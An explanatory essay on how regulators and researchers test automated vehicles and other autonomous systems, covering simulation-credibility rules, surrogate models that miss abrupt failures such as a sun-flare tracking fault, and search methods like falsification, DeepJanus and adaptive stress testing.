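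Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in presenting these requirements as demanding. The requirements do ask for more than a list of passed tests, but the manufacturer chooses the coverage metric, and a poor one can hide a gap. If the braking car's manufacturer defined coverage as the share of whole degrees of sun height tested, its 91 tests would score 100% and still miss the flare. The passages Foretellix quotes don't require manufacturers to show how quickly the margin can change between tests, or to look for places where it jumps.

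Three proposals for the guidance, all from April 2026, concern this gap. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they choose and how many. The revised wording no longer mentions statistical methods for deciding how many tests are enough, so a manufacturer could justify its number by engineering judgement alone.

*ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, would let assessors ask for evidence on scenarios missing from the manufacturer's tests. They could also vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges of scenarios already tested. For example, they could ask for a run with the sun at 12.5°. But they would need either a reason to suspect that height or many random variations, because twenty randomly chosen heights would have only about an 8.5% chance of hitting the flare band.

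The third proposal, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), could make large numbers of tests practical. Under it, assessors may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, as long as the tests stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. An assessor could then test the 673 random sun heights needed for a 95% chance of finding the flare, though the proposal doesn't require this. The search would find the real fault only if the simulator put the flare at the right height.

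Regulators are also considering wider use of virtual tests in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to base this on the new automated-driving regulation. They had not yet agreed on credibility levels, how to treat uncertainty, or safety margins. With a safety margin, a simulated car might have to stop at least 2 m short of a pedestrian to pass, instead of just avoiding contact. That would allow for small errors in the simulated brakes, but it wouldn't help if no test fell within the flare band.

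### An international standard for simulators

The UN rules require a simulation to be credible, and ISO/PAS 34506:2026 offers a common method for showing that it is. The International Organization for Standardization published the document in 2026 for virtual test environments used with automated vehicles. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* says ISO/PAS 34506 can support the evidence for approval under Regulation No. 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements.

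The standard qualifies a simulation at three levels: how it performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it. For the braking car, an assessor might first check whether the simulated car stops where the real one does. At the second level they might ask how the programmers tested changes to the brake model, and at the third whether the engineers used the simulator only for the speeds and weather it suits.

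All three levels concern the simulator, so a simulator could do well on all of them even if the car it tests has a dangerous jump in behaviour that nobody has looked for. The standard may also need extending as simulators change. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British driverless-car developer that contributed to the standard, told Highways News he hoped it would develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

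### The European Union's rules

The EU has had its own rules since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 covers *type approval* of fully automated vehicles, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer can sell it. According to its introduction on EUR-Lex, the regulation sets criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains".

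Authorities assess a simulation's credibility by five properties: what it can do, how closely its results match real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the operating domain and the assessment. Manufacturers must document how they verified and validated the simulation. They must also do a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they change the simulation's parameters to find which most affect the results.

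A sensitivity analysis could reveal an abrupt change, but engineers usually use it to find which parameters need the most careful measurement. An engineer who varied the simulated sun's height in steps of a whole degree might miss such a change and conclude that the height doesn't matter.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the EU's approach useful but "general and qualitative", and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. It compares five frameworks for assessing credibility, including one from NASA, and finds that all of them cover only single simulation models. This is a serious weakness for driving simulators, which combine models of brakes, cameras, weather and other road users, because the models' errors can interact.

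*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the criteria for virtual toolchains unchanged. It mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. The EU's 2022 scheme exempts fully automated vehicles from some approval rules, but only for up to 1,500 registrations a year of each vehicle type. The amendment opens the way to approving cars with valet parking in unlimited numbers.

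The valet-parking tests concentrate on places where failures seem likely. Testers put the smallest person the car is meant to detect in eight positions, including behind a curve and within a metre of where a ramp levels out. A car's view of the ground changes quickly at such points. Testers also cover the sensors and place hard-to-detect objects at random in the car's path. The authority can ask for more scenarios. This is a limited search for abrupt failures, based on what tends to cause them, but the regulation doesn't require testers to move the person in small steps around each position.

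A speed limit of 30 km/h reduces the danger from whatever the tests miss. At that speed the car needs about 13.8 m to stop, even if the flare delays its reaction by the extra 0.6 s. It would stop well short of a pedestrian 30 m ahead, but people in car parks often step out much closer.

### The US military's manual

DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets out the US military's separate rules for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. When testers use simulation to supplement live data, they must follow the department's procedures for verification, validation and accreditation. They must also connect the live system to virtual and constructive simulations so that they can explore its operating conditions thoroughly and study its failures safely.

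The manual comes closer than the civilian rules to requiring testers to explain why results from tested configurations should hold in untested ones. Testers must define the system's operating conditions, collect evidence and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space". That rationale would be the natural place to justify a limit on how fast the margin changes, but the manual doesn't specify what makes a rationale adequate.

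The manual's suggested methods include *combinatorial testing*, which systematically covers combinations of inputs. With ten conditions and five settings each, a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. Such tests would reveal a car that fails only when low sun coincides with a wet road. They would miss a failure that occurs only with the sun at 12.5° if the chosen settings were 0°, 10°, 20°, 40° and 60°. The manual also suggests *fuzz testing*, in which testers feed a system random and unexpected inputs. Fuzz tests can try values between the chosen settings, but the manual doesn't specify how many tests to run.

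Its scope is also narrower than its title suggests. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), generative AI and other advanced types until the department has mature procedures for testing them. It therefore does not cover language-model agents.

### Leaving some questions to the road

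In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson of Lund University (2026) argues that the European approach makes public roads part of the laboratory and the public subjects of the experiment. He argues that Regulation 2022/1426 never resolves the uncertainties within the approval process and relies on adjusting the technology and the rules once the cars are on sale. He also observes that scenario tests evaluate a vehicle's overall behaviour and not the workings of its parts.

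Regulators openly rely on evidence gathered after approval. Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the new UN texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News reports that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report on their systems' performance on the road, and that vehicles must store safety-relevant data. So Eriksson and the regulators largely agree about how approval works but disagree about whether it is acceptable. The regulators' position has some merit, because nobody can drive enough miles before release to establish whether a system is safe, but the pedestrians who encounter the cars haven't agreed to take part in gathering the evidence afterwards.

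The larger the fleet, the more harm occurs before monitoring leads to a repair. Suppose the flare causes one collision per 10 million km, each car drives 50,000 km a year, and the manufacturer needs three months to find and fix the fault. A fleet of 1,500 cars would have about two collisions in that time, while a fleet of 150,000 would have nearly 190. Limits on numbers, such as the EU's small-series cap, and staged release therefore make it less dangerous to rely on monitoring.

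Monitoring can also find a fault before anyone is hurt, if manufacturers look for late reactions as well as collisions. With a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the flare would make the car stop 8.5 m away instead of 17.5 m. Nobody would be in danger, but the car's records would show that it reacted 0.6 s late, and harmless delays like this would be far more common than collisions. An engineer could find the flare band by comparing reaction times at different sun heights. But if the car keeps its records only after a crash, the manufacturer will not learn of the flare until there is a collision.

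## Surrogate models and what they do at a jump

UN Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to explore the values that can vary within a scenario, but does not specify the technique. Suppose one detailed simulation of the braking car takes five minutes. Simulating 250 configurations would take about 21 hours, and a million would take nine and a half years. Engineers can instead simulate a few hundred configurations and use a surrogate model to estimate the results for the rest.

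### The testing loop

Testers begin by spreading a small number of tests over the operating domain. They might use a *Latin hypercube*, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice. With thirty tests, this gives thirty different speeds, thirty different distances and so on. The testers then run the tests in simulation and fit the surrogate to the results.

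Next, they use a formula called an *acquisition function* to score configurations that they haven't simulated. They simulate the one with the highest score, or several with high scores, then add the results to the data and fit the surrogate again. In one experiment in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) start with 30 simulations and add ten at a time until they have 250.

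Testers usually stop when they run out of budget or when two successive surrogates hardly differ. The second criterion is risky because a surrogate stops changing when new results agree with its predictions, which also happens when every test misses the failure region.

### How a Gaussian process predicts

Many testers use a *Gaussian process* as the surrogate, because it gives each prediction a standard deviation as well as a value. It treats the margins in all configurations as random quantities that follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. A function called the *kernel* sets how strongly the margins in any two configurations are related. A common choice is

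k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the two configurations, s is the typical size of the margin's variation, and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which margins stay similar. Two configurations much closer together than ℓ should have nearly the same margin. Two that are several length scales apart tell us almost nothing about each other.

Let y be the list of test results, measured from their typical value. Let K be the table of kernel values for every pair of tests, and k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each test. If the results contain no noise, the predicted margin m(x), also measured from the typical value, and its variance σ²(x) are

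m(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the test results, and tests near x usually get the largest weights. The variance is s² before any tests are run and falls as tests accumulate around x.

Once the kernel is fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the tests are, not on their results y, which don't appear in the variance formula. As Betti and colleagues explain, this lets testers plan a whole batch at once, because they can update the standard deviations before any results arrive. But a small standard deviation then means only that there are tests nearby and that they are informative under the kernel's assumptions.

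This kernel assumes that the margin is extremely smooth and that s and ℓ are the same throughout the operating domain. Testers who expect a rougher margin can use a kernel from the Matérn family, which allows kinks and sharper bends. But even the roughest kernel in common use assumes the margin has no jumps.

There are several rules for choosing the next test. The simplest picks the configuration with the largest standard deviation, wherever it is. The *straddle* rule looks for the edge of the failure region by scoring each configuration as

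1.96 σ(x) − |predicted margin|

A configuration with a predicted margin of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m scores 0.94. One with a predicted margin of 7.5 m and a standard deviation of 2 m scores −3.58. The rule ranks the first configuration higher because it could easily fail.

### The surrogate after 91 passes

When the testers run the braking car at every whole degree of sun height, all 91 results are 7.5 m. Each entry in y is a result minus this typical value, so every entry is zero. The weighted sum is therefore zero, and the surrogate predicts 7.5 m at every height.

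Fitting software usually chooses the s and ℓ that make the results most probable. With 91 identical results, it would push s towards zero and report almost no uncertainty anywhere. Suppose the testers are more cautious and fix s at 3 m and ℓ at 2°. To find the standard deviation at 12.5°, we can use just the tests at 12° and 13°. The kernel gives a correlation of 0.969 between 12.5° and each test, and 0.882 between the two tests. The variance at 12.5° is then

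s² × (1 − 2 × 0.969² / 1.882) ≈ 0.002 s²

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.13 m, and including the other tests would make it smaller. The real margin at 12.5° is −1.5 m, which is 9 m, or nearly 70 standard deviations, below the prediction.

Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the problem. In this check, testers leave out one result at a time and see how well the surrogate predicts it from the rest. Here the surrogate would predict every omitted result perfectly.

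The straddle rule doesn't help either, because it gives 12.5° about the same score as 40.5°. If the testers instead chose the point with the largest standard deviation each time, they would work through the half degrees and hit the flare within 90 more tests. But that only makes the grid finer, and tests at the half degrees would have missed a band that ran from 12.55° to 12.95°.

### The surrogate after one failure

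Suppose the testers do run 12.5° and add a margin of −1.5 m to the data. A margin that varies over a length scale of 2° is very unlikely to fall by 9 m in half a degree, so the software will fit a shorter one. With ℓ at 0.5° and s still at 3 m, the formulas give the following predictions:

| Height of the sun | Real margin | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5° | 7.5 m | 11.7 m |
| 12° | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
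| 12.2° | 7.5 m | 2.6 m |
| 12.4° | −1.5 m | −1.0 m |
| 12.5° | −1.5 m | −1.5 m |

The surrogate predicts a steep slope where the real result jumps. At 12.2° the car still stops just as safely, but the prediction is almost 5 m too low, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 m. At 11.5° the prediction is too high, because a smooth curve that climbs steeply to 7.5 m can't level off at once. The same errors appear on the other side of 12.5°.

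The predicted margin reaches zero at about 12.33°, which is close to the real edge of the failure region at 12.3° only by luck. If the flare began at 12.05° or 12.45°, the tests at 12°, 12.5° and 13° would have given the same results, and the surrogate would have predicted the same edge.

The shorter length scale also applies everywhere else. At 40.5° the standard deviation rises from 0.13 m to about 1.8 m, although the testers have learned nothing new about that height. If they now choose tests by standard deviation, they will run most of them far from the flare.

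### What the error bound covers

Gaussian processes have a mathematical guarantee, which at first seems to rule out an error of 70 standard deviations. For exact, noise-free results,

|true margin − predicted margin| ≤ ‖f‖ × σ(x)

where ‖f‖ is the *norm* of the margin function (again measured from its typical value) in the kernel's space. This space contains the functions that can be built from the kernel's own smooth bumps, and the norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is. The bound holds because σ(x) is the worst error that the weighted sum can make for any function with a norm of 1. For a function with a norm of 5, the worst error is five times as large.

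The norm depends on the whole function, including the untested parts. With s at 3 m and ℓ at 2°, a smooth dip 9 m deep and several degrees wide has a norm of 3. If the testers assumed that the norm of the car's margin was at most 3, the bound would limit the error at 12.5° to about 0.4 m. But a smooth function that passes through 7.5 m at 12°, −1.5 m at 12.5° and 7.5 m at 13° has a norm of at least 68.

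A function with a true jump isn't in the kernel's space, because every function in that space is continuous. Its norm counts as infinite, so the bound puts no finite limit on the error.

Tests cannot confirm an assumed norm or a Lipschitz constant, so testers can rely on the bound only if they have another reason to believe the margin is smooth.

### How fast the errors shrink

With N tests spread evenly over d inputs, the distance between neighbouring tests shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). If the margin has p continuous derivatives, a suitable surrogate's largest error shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−p/d), so smoother functions need fewer tests. The braking car's margin is quadratic in speed, and if the testers know this, three tests at different speeds are enough to fit it exactly.

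At a jump, the largest error stops shrinking. Between the nearest pass and the nearest failure there is always a stretch where the results fit either outcome. The safest guess is halfway, which for the flare is still 4.5 m wrong in one case or the other. More tests only shorten this stretch, so the average error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) at best. The table shows how many times as many evenly spread tests it takes to halve the error:

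| Inputs varied | Largest error, margin with two derivatives | Average error, margin with a jump | Largest error, margin with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | No number is enough |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | No number is enough |

Once testers have found the edge, they can do better by concentrating their tests near it. With one input, each test at the midpoint of the interval that contains the edge halves that interval. With several inputs, the edge is a surface that testers have to locate in many places. Locating it to within 1% of each input's range takes on the order of 100^(d−1) tests for d inputs, or a million for four, unless testers can assume that the surface is smooth.

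### Splitting the input space

Gramacy and Lee handle jumps by fitting several Gaussian processes instead of one. *Bayesian treed Gaussian process models with an application to computer modeling* (2007) describes their *treed* model, which they developed for simulations of a rocket booster. Slight changes in the booster's re-entry speed or angle can sharply change its lift, but its behaviour is close to linear over much of the input space.

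A decision tree divides the inputs with questions such as "is the sun above 12.3°?", and each part gets its own Gaussian process, with its own length scale and variance. Because nobody knows the right tree in advance, the method averages the predictions of many trees, weighting each tree by how plausible it is given the data. Where a straight line fits well, the model can use one instead of a Gaussian process, which saves computation.

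*Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments* (2008) uses the treed model to choose further simulations. Since each part has its own variance, rough behaviour in one part doesn't make the model's predictions uncertain everywhere. For the braking car, a split at each edge of the flare band would remove the false slope and keep the predictions at 40.5° precise.

The treed model needs enough data to justify a split. A single failure at 12.5° might be the bottom of a steep dip, and one result is not enough to fit a separate Gaussian process. The testers would need several tests inside a band 0.4° wide and several just outside it, so they would already have to know roughly where the band was.

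Each split also divides the cases at one value of a single input. This works for the flare, which depends only on the sun's height. But whether the car stops in time also depends on speed and distance together, and the boundary between stopping and hitting is a curve. A tree can only approximate that curve with a staircase of many small splits.

The problem gets worse with more inputs. *Mind the Jumps* (Adjetey and She, 2025) reports that tree-based models work well in some cases with up to about five inputs. Adjetey and She left these models out of their larger experiments, partly because with ten inputs the models could take several hours to run and often failed to converge.

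### Leaving out results that don't fit

Adjetey and She propose a model that predicts the margin in one configuration by fitting a small Gaussian process to only the nearest test results, so it doesn't have to map the regions. If the configuration is close to a jump, some of these results will be on the wrong side of it. The model therefore gives each result its own adjustment, γ, which can cancel that result's influence. It can use only a limited number of adjustments, so it applies them to the results that fit worst.

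The limit can be a fixed share of the neighbours, such as 15%, or the model can set it from the data. To do this, the model finds the median result and the typical distance of results from the median, and counts any result more than about three times that distance from the median as a possible outlier.

This worked well in a test on artificial data with two inputs. At a point where several regions met, the prediction error was 2.85 when the model could discard 10% of the neighbours, 0.35 when it could discard 30%, and 0.31 with the automatic limit. Well inside one region, discarding more neighbours made the error slightly larger because it removed useful data.

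The results on real measurements were more mixed. One dataset contained 52 attempts to grow carbon nanotubes, where the yield stays near zero over a wide range of conditions and then suddenly rises. The new model's squared error was 1.05, the same as a simpler tree-based method's and slightly below the treed Gaussian process's 1.10. On cancer-cell data, the treed Gaussian process's error was about 6% lower than the new model's.

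The new model's main advantage is handling many inputs. Adjetey and She tested it on artificial functions with a jump between two regions, using ten training results per input. With ten inputs, its squared error was 5.57, against 5.79 for a multi-layer Gaussian process and more than 7.6 for two earlier models designed for jumps. With 300 inputs, which the two earlier models couldn't handle, its error was 6.93, against 7.04 for the multi-layer model. Its lead over the multi-layer model is small, and each prediction takes 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. At 0.3 seconds each, a million predictions would take about three and a half days.

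The model relies on most of a configuration's neighbours being on the same side of the jump as the configuration itself. This is reasonable near the border between two large regions, but dangerous near a small failure region, where a single result that disagrees with all its neighbours may be the most important one in the dataset. For the braking car at 12.4°, the ten nearest tests might be nine passes and the failure at 12.5°. The automatic rule would remove the failure as an outlier and predict a safe 7.5 m.

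### Tracing the edge directly

Testers who mainly want to know where the car fails don't need to predict the margin everywhere. Betti and colleagues treat the problem as sorting configurations into two groups, such as passes and failures, and look for the border between them. This avoids a difficulty that jumps cause for a Gaussian process, which locates the border by finding where the predicted margin is zero. The flare makes the real margin jump from 7.5 m to −1.5 m without ever being zero.

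They use a *support vector machine*, a method that draws a border between two groups while keeping as far as it can from the examples on both sides. It calculates a score

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on which group test i belongs to, k is a kernel, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The sign of g(x) gives the predicted group, and the border is where g(x) is zero. Most of the weights are usually zero, because only tests near the border affect where it lies.

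Always choosing the test closest to the estimated border tends to concentrate tests on the same stretch. On one wavy border, this rule left whole sections unexplored, and its worst error was larger than that of evenly spread tests. Betti and colleagues instead treat g(x)² as the height of a landscape, with the border as the floor of a valley, and compute the paths of imaginary balls rolling along it. These paths provide 2,000 candidate configurations close to the border. The method picks five or ten that are far from one another and from earlier tests, and runs only those in the simulator. In a timing test, choosing candidates took about a minute over the whole search, which is negligible if each simulation takes several minutes.

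The researchers compared the method with Gaussian processes that used a Matérn kernel and the straddle rule. They measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which is 1 for a perfect border and falls if the model misses members of a group or adds false ones. In one experiment, the models had to predict which of two hollows a rolling ball would end up in, given its launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. The Gaussian process did well with few simulations, but only the support vector machines reached an F1 score of 0.97 within the limit of 250 simulations.

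Another experiment simulated a genetic switch in which two proteins suppress each other until one dominates. It varied four inputs and repeated the search from 200 different starting sets. The Gaussian process didn't reach 0.95 in any of the searches. Only the rolling-ball method reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of them.

Its advantage over the other support vector machines grew when the researchers increased the number of inputs from two to six on an artificial border, but there was little difference with the ball and the two hollows. On the most sharply curved border, spreading the tests evenly worked best in the early rounds.

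The method assumes that the starting tests include both passes and failures. If there are 91 passes and no failures, it has no border to trace. It can also miss a second failure region, because its candidates stay close to the border it has already found. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear reason why it would find a separate region.

The method also works only for deterministic simulators. The driving system TFv6 sometimes passed and sometimes stopped at the same gap between parked cars, so it has no single border of this kind. Because the method uses only the group each run falls into, it can't distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one. Testers who also need the margin can trace the border first and then fit a separate surrogate on each side.

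### A drone surrogate on unfamiliar routes

A useful surrogate can become unreliable when testers apply it to a new setting. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, tested PX4-Avoidance, software that steers a drone around obstacles. Each test placed two box-shaped obstacles, described by ten numbers, near the flight path. The researchers trained a neural network on 2,716 simulations of a single straight flight to predict how close the drone would come to an obstacle. They counted a test as critical if the distance was less than 1.5 m.

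The researchers then used the surrogate on three other missions. For each, they chose one straight section of the route and rotated and shifted the obstacles so that this section matched the training flight. They used the surrogate to screen many random layouts, kept those with the smallest predicted distances, and then looked for replacements that would make the set more varied. They simulated only the layouts that remained.

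On simulations of the training flight held back for checking, the surrogate's typical error was 0.50 m. It was larger on all three new missions:

| Mission | Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Typical error | Simulated tests that were critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

Shrinah and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the extra crossings. The surrogate was trained on flights that pass the obstacles once, so it couldn't account for a drone that returns to them from another direction. On CS5, the typical error was almost as large as the 1.5 m limit it was meant to predict.

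The way the tests were chosen probably added to the error. The surrogate picked layouts with small predicted distances, and its predictions for those layouts are more likely than average to be too low. This may partly explain why the error rose even on CS4, which has only one crossing.

The surrogate was still useful for finding dangerous layouts. Of 900 simulations, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with about 10% of the random layouts used for training. But the random layouts were run on the training flight and the 900 simulations on three other missions, so some of the difference may be due to the missions. Running random layouts on the same three missions would give a fairer comparison.

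The researchers also repeated the simulations for 60 layouts that had been critical in one simulation. When they averaged the distance over three more simulations of each, only 53 were still critical.

A search can tolerate errors like these because the simulator checks every layout the surrogate selects. The rejected layouts go unchecked, and with a typical error of 1.46 m, many of them could be critical too. The surrogate can therefore help testers find failures, but it can't support a claim that the remaining layouts are safe.

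### Reusing a surrogate for a different agent

Developers often have many results from an earlier system but few from the one they want to release. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how to adapt an old surrogate to a new agent. They used three simulated tasks: three pursuers catching a prey, three agents moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot walking over rough ground. For each task, they trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure, using at least half a million results from one agent, and then used the network to test another agent.

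During testing, the method usually picks situations in which the surrogate predicts a failure probability above 50%, but it picks some at random. After every 5,000 tests, it trains the network further on the new results. This takes a lot of data, so the researchers also tried an approach that needs less. They combined three existing surrogates and mainly adjusted the weight given to each, correcting for the biased choice of tests.

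They scored the surrogates by *average precision*, which is 1 if a surrogate ranks every real failure above every pass:

| Surrogate | Catching prey | Reaching landmarks | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old surrogate, no new tests | 0.081 | 0.119 | 0.182 |
| Old surrogate retrained, 10,000 tests | 0.104 | 0.213 | 0.208 |
| Old surrogate retrained, 150,000 tests | 0.156 | 0.592 | 0.267 |
| Three surrogates with equal weights, no new tests | 0.129 | 0.468 | 0.195 |
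| Three surrogates with adjusted weights, 10,000 tests | 0.146 | 0.541 | 0.223 |

Retraining helped in every task, but in two of them the surrogate was still poor after 150,000 tests. Adjusting the weights seems much more efficient, since with 10,000 tests it beat retraining in all three tasks. But one of the three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test. Used alone, without any new tests, it scored 0.151, 0.668 and 0.214. With more tests, the method gave it over 90% of the weight. The experiment shows that the method can identify a good surrogate among poor ones, but developers testing a new agent wouldn't normally have a good one to include.

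The random tests helped the network predict more of the real failures. In the prey task, Yang and colleagues left them out, so the network learned only from situations in which it already expected failure. By the end, 35% of the failures it predicted were real, up from 6% at the start, but it predicted only 10% of all real failures, down from 56%. When half the tests were random, it predicted 42% of all real failures, though only 15% of the failures it predicted were real.

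Software updates create the same problem for the braking car. Suppose a new version of the tracker loses the pedestrian at 31.5° instead of 12.5°. Testers guided by a surrogate fitted to the old version would return to 12.5°, where the car now stops safely. They would find the new fault only if they also tested some heights that the surrogate predicted were safe.

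## Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures without a surrogate, by running the simulator and using each result to choose the next configuration. In this approach, called *falsification*, they take a claim such as "the car never hits a pedestrian" and try to disprove it by looking for the configuration x with the smallest margin f(x). A single configuration with a margin of zero or less is enough to disprove the claim. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that such searches can handle much larger systems than methods that check every possibility, but generally can't prove that a system has no failures.

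### Turning a rule into a number

To search for the smallest margin, testers first have to turn the rule into a number. Suppose a car must always stay more than 2 m away from a cyclist. The simulator records the distance at every step, and the margin is

f(x) = smallest distance during the run − 2 m

If the recorded distances are 6 m, 3.1 m, 2.6 m and 4 m, the margin is 0.6 m.

More complicated rules work in much the same way. "Always" means taking the smallest value over time, and "at some point" means taking the largest. If two conditions must both hold, the margin is the smaller of their margins, and if either is enough, it is the larger. For example, the rule might allow the car within 2 m of the cyclist if it is moving slower than 1 m/s. At each step, testers take the larger of (distance − 2) and (1 − speed), and the margin is the smallest of these values over the run. This compares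 metres with metres per second, so the testers have to decide what difference in speed counts the same as one metre of distance.

The choice of number affects where the search goes. Lee and colleagues looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ranked the safe encounters by the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest. By this measure, an aircraft passing 300 feet directly above another is closer to failure than one passing 510 feet to the side at the same height. But the first is 200 feet outside the vertical limit, while the second is only 10 feet outside the horizontal limit. Under the rule for combining conditions, the margin would be the larger of (horizontal distance / 500 − 1) and (vertical distance / 100 − 1), which is 2 for the first aircraft and 0.02 for the second.

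The number also determines what counts as a failure. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) tested a lane-keeping system, using as its margin half the lane's width minus the greatest distance between the car's centre and the middle of the lane during the run. In a lane 4 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide could have its centre 1.9 m from the middle and still pass with a margin of 0.1 m, although 0.8 m of the car would be over the line.

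### A margin that gives no hint

At 15 m/s the braking car normally stops in 22.5 m. Suppose testers vary the pedestrian's distance from 23 m to 60 m and the sun's height from 0° to 90°. Each metre closer reduces the margin by a metre, so a search soon settles near 23 m, where the car stops with 0.5 m to spare. The margin doesn't guide the search towards any particular sun height, because at any given distance it is the same at 5°, 12° and 80°. The testers therefore see no sign of the tracker fault until a collision occurs.

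The search still saves some work by finding the dangerous distances. During the flare the car needs 31.5 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian only in the shortest 23% of the range of distances. If the testers chose both inputs at random, they would need about 2,900 runs for a 95% chance of a collision. If they kept to the shortest distances and chose only the sun's height at random, they would need 673.

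Testers might do better by minimising the tracker's score for the pedestrian instead. Suppose that score fell gradually from 0.99 at 10° to 0.7 at 12.2°, just before the tracker lost the pedestrian. A search for low scores would then lead to the flare, even though the car's margin gave no warning. Riccio and Tonella used scores in this way when they tested a program that reads handwritten digits. Their margin was the program's score for the correct digit minus its highest score for any other. This approach works only if testers can see the scores, and if the scores change before the behaviour does.

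### Evolutionary search

An *evolutionary search* improves a whole group of configurations at once. For the braking car, the testers might simulate twenty random combinations of speed, distance and sun height, and keep the ten with the smallest margins. They then make ten new configurations by slightly changing the ones they kept (*mutation*) or by combining the speed from one with the distance from another (*crossover*), and simulate those. After many rounds, most of the group should be dangerous configurations. Automated auditors of language models can search conversations in a similar way.

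The survivors tend to become alike, which can make the search worse than random testing at finding an isolated failure. Suppose all ten survivors have the sun near 50°, and each mutation moves it by at most 5°. The search would need at least eight rounds to reach the flare band, and the results would not guide it there. Random tests would be spread over all sun heights.

*Novelty search* reduces this problem by also rewarding configurations that differ from those already found. It takes somewhat longer to find the smallest margin, but it finds a more varied set of failures.

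### Searching for the boundary

Testers may want to know where failures begin as well as how bad they can get. In their 2017 and 2018 work on testing autonomous vehicles, Mullins and colleagues searched for the boundary between different outcomes. Riccio and Tonella's tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't.

DeepJanus starts with inputs that the system handles correctly. It pairs each one with a slightly changed copy, then runs an evolutionary search using two scores. The first score rewards a pair for being far from the pairs already saved and penalises it if its own two members are far apart. The second is the product of the two members' margins, which are positive when the system succeeds and negative when it fails. A negative product therefore means that the boundary between success and failure lies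 between the two members. If both members fail, the product is positive, so the tool doesn't count them as a boundary pair.

DeepJanus saves each boundary pair that is far enough from those already saved. If a new pair is too similar to a saved one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose members are closer together. It also regularly replaces some of the least promising pairs with new ones, favouring starting inputs that haven't yet led to a boundary.

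Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on a well-trained and a poorly trained version of the lane-keeping system. American road guidelines recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at 15 mph, the speed in the tests. Of the 142 boundary roads on which the well-trained version left its lane, only one met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorly trained version. So almost all of the better system's failures were on roads that engineers shouldn't build. The difference arose partly because the researchers had trained the poor version on a single wavy road.

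The results for handwritten digits were less reassuring. The better of two classifiers was right 99.1% of the time on a standard test, but it still failed on digits that people could read. The researchers showed people 90 digits that DeepJanus had made the classifier misread, and the people read 69 correctly.

Riccio and Tonella compared DeepJanus with DLFuzz, a tool that alters individual pixels, and found that DeepJanus explored more of the boundary. They didn't compare it with random testing. In the braking car example, nothing would guide DeepJanus towards the flare until one member of a pair landed inside the band.

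### Looking for likely failures

The situation with the smallest margin may be absurd, such as a pedestrian hiding behind a van and leaping out too late for any car to avoid them. Engineers learn little from such a case. *Adaptive stress testing*, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead looks for the most likely way for a system to fail.

It treats a test as a game played against the system. At each time step, the search chooses a *disturbance*, which is anything uncertain in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. The number of possible games is enormous. With three options at each of 50 steps there are 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23. Lee and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to find moves that earn a high total reward. The reward has three parts:

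- a fixed bonus R if the run ends in a failure
- minus the miss distance if the run ends safely
- at every earlier step, the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the last part gives likelier sequences a higher reward. Suppose that every half second a pedestrian keeps walking with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.09 or turns back with probability 0.01. A collision that needs five steps of walking and one turn has a probability of 0.9^5 × 0.01, or 0.0059. Since ln(0.0059) = −5.1, its reward is the bonus minus 5.1. A collision that needs three steps of walking and three turns is about 8,100 times less likely, and its reward is the bonus minus 14.1. This difference steers the search towards the first collision.

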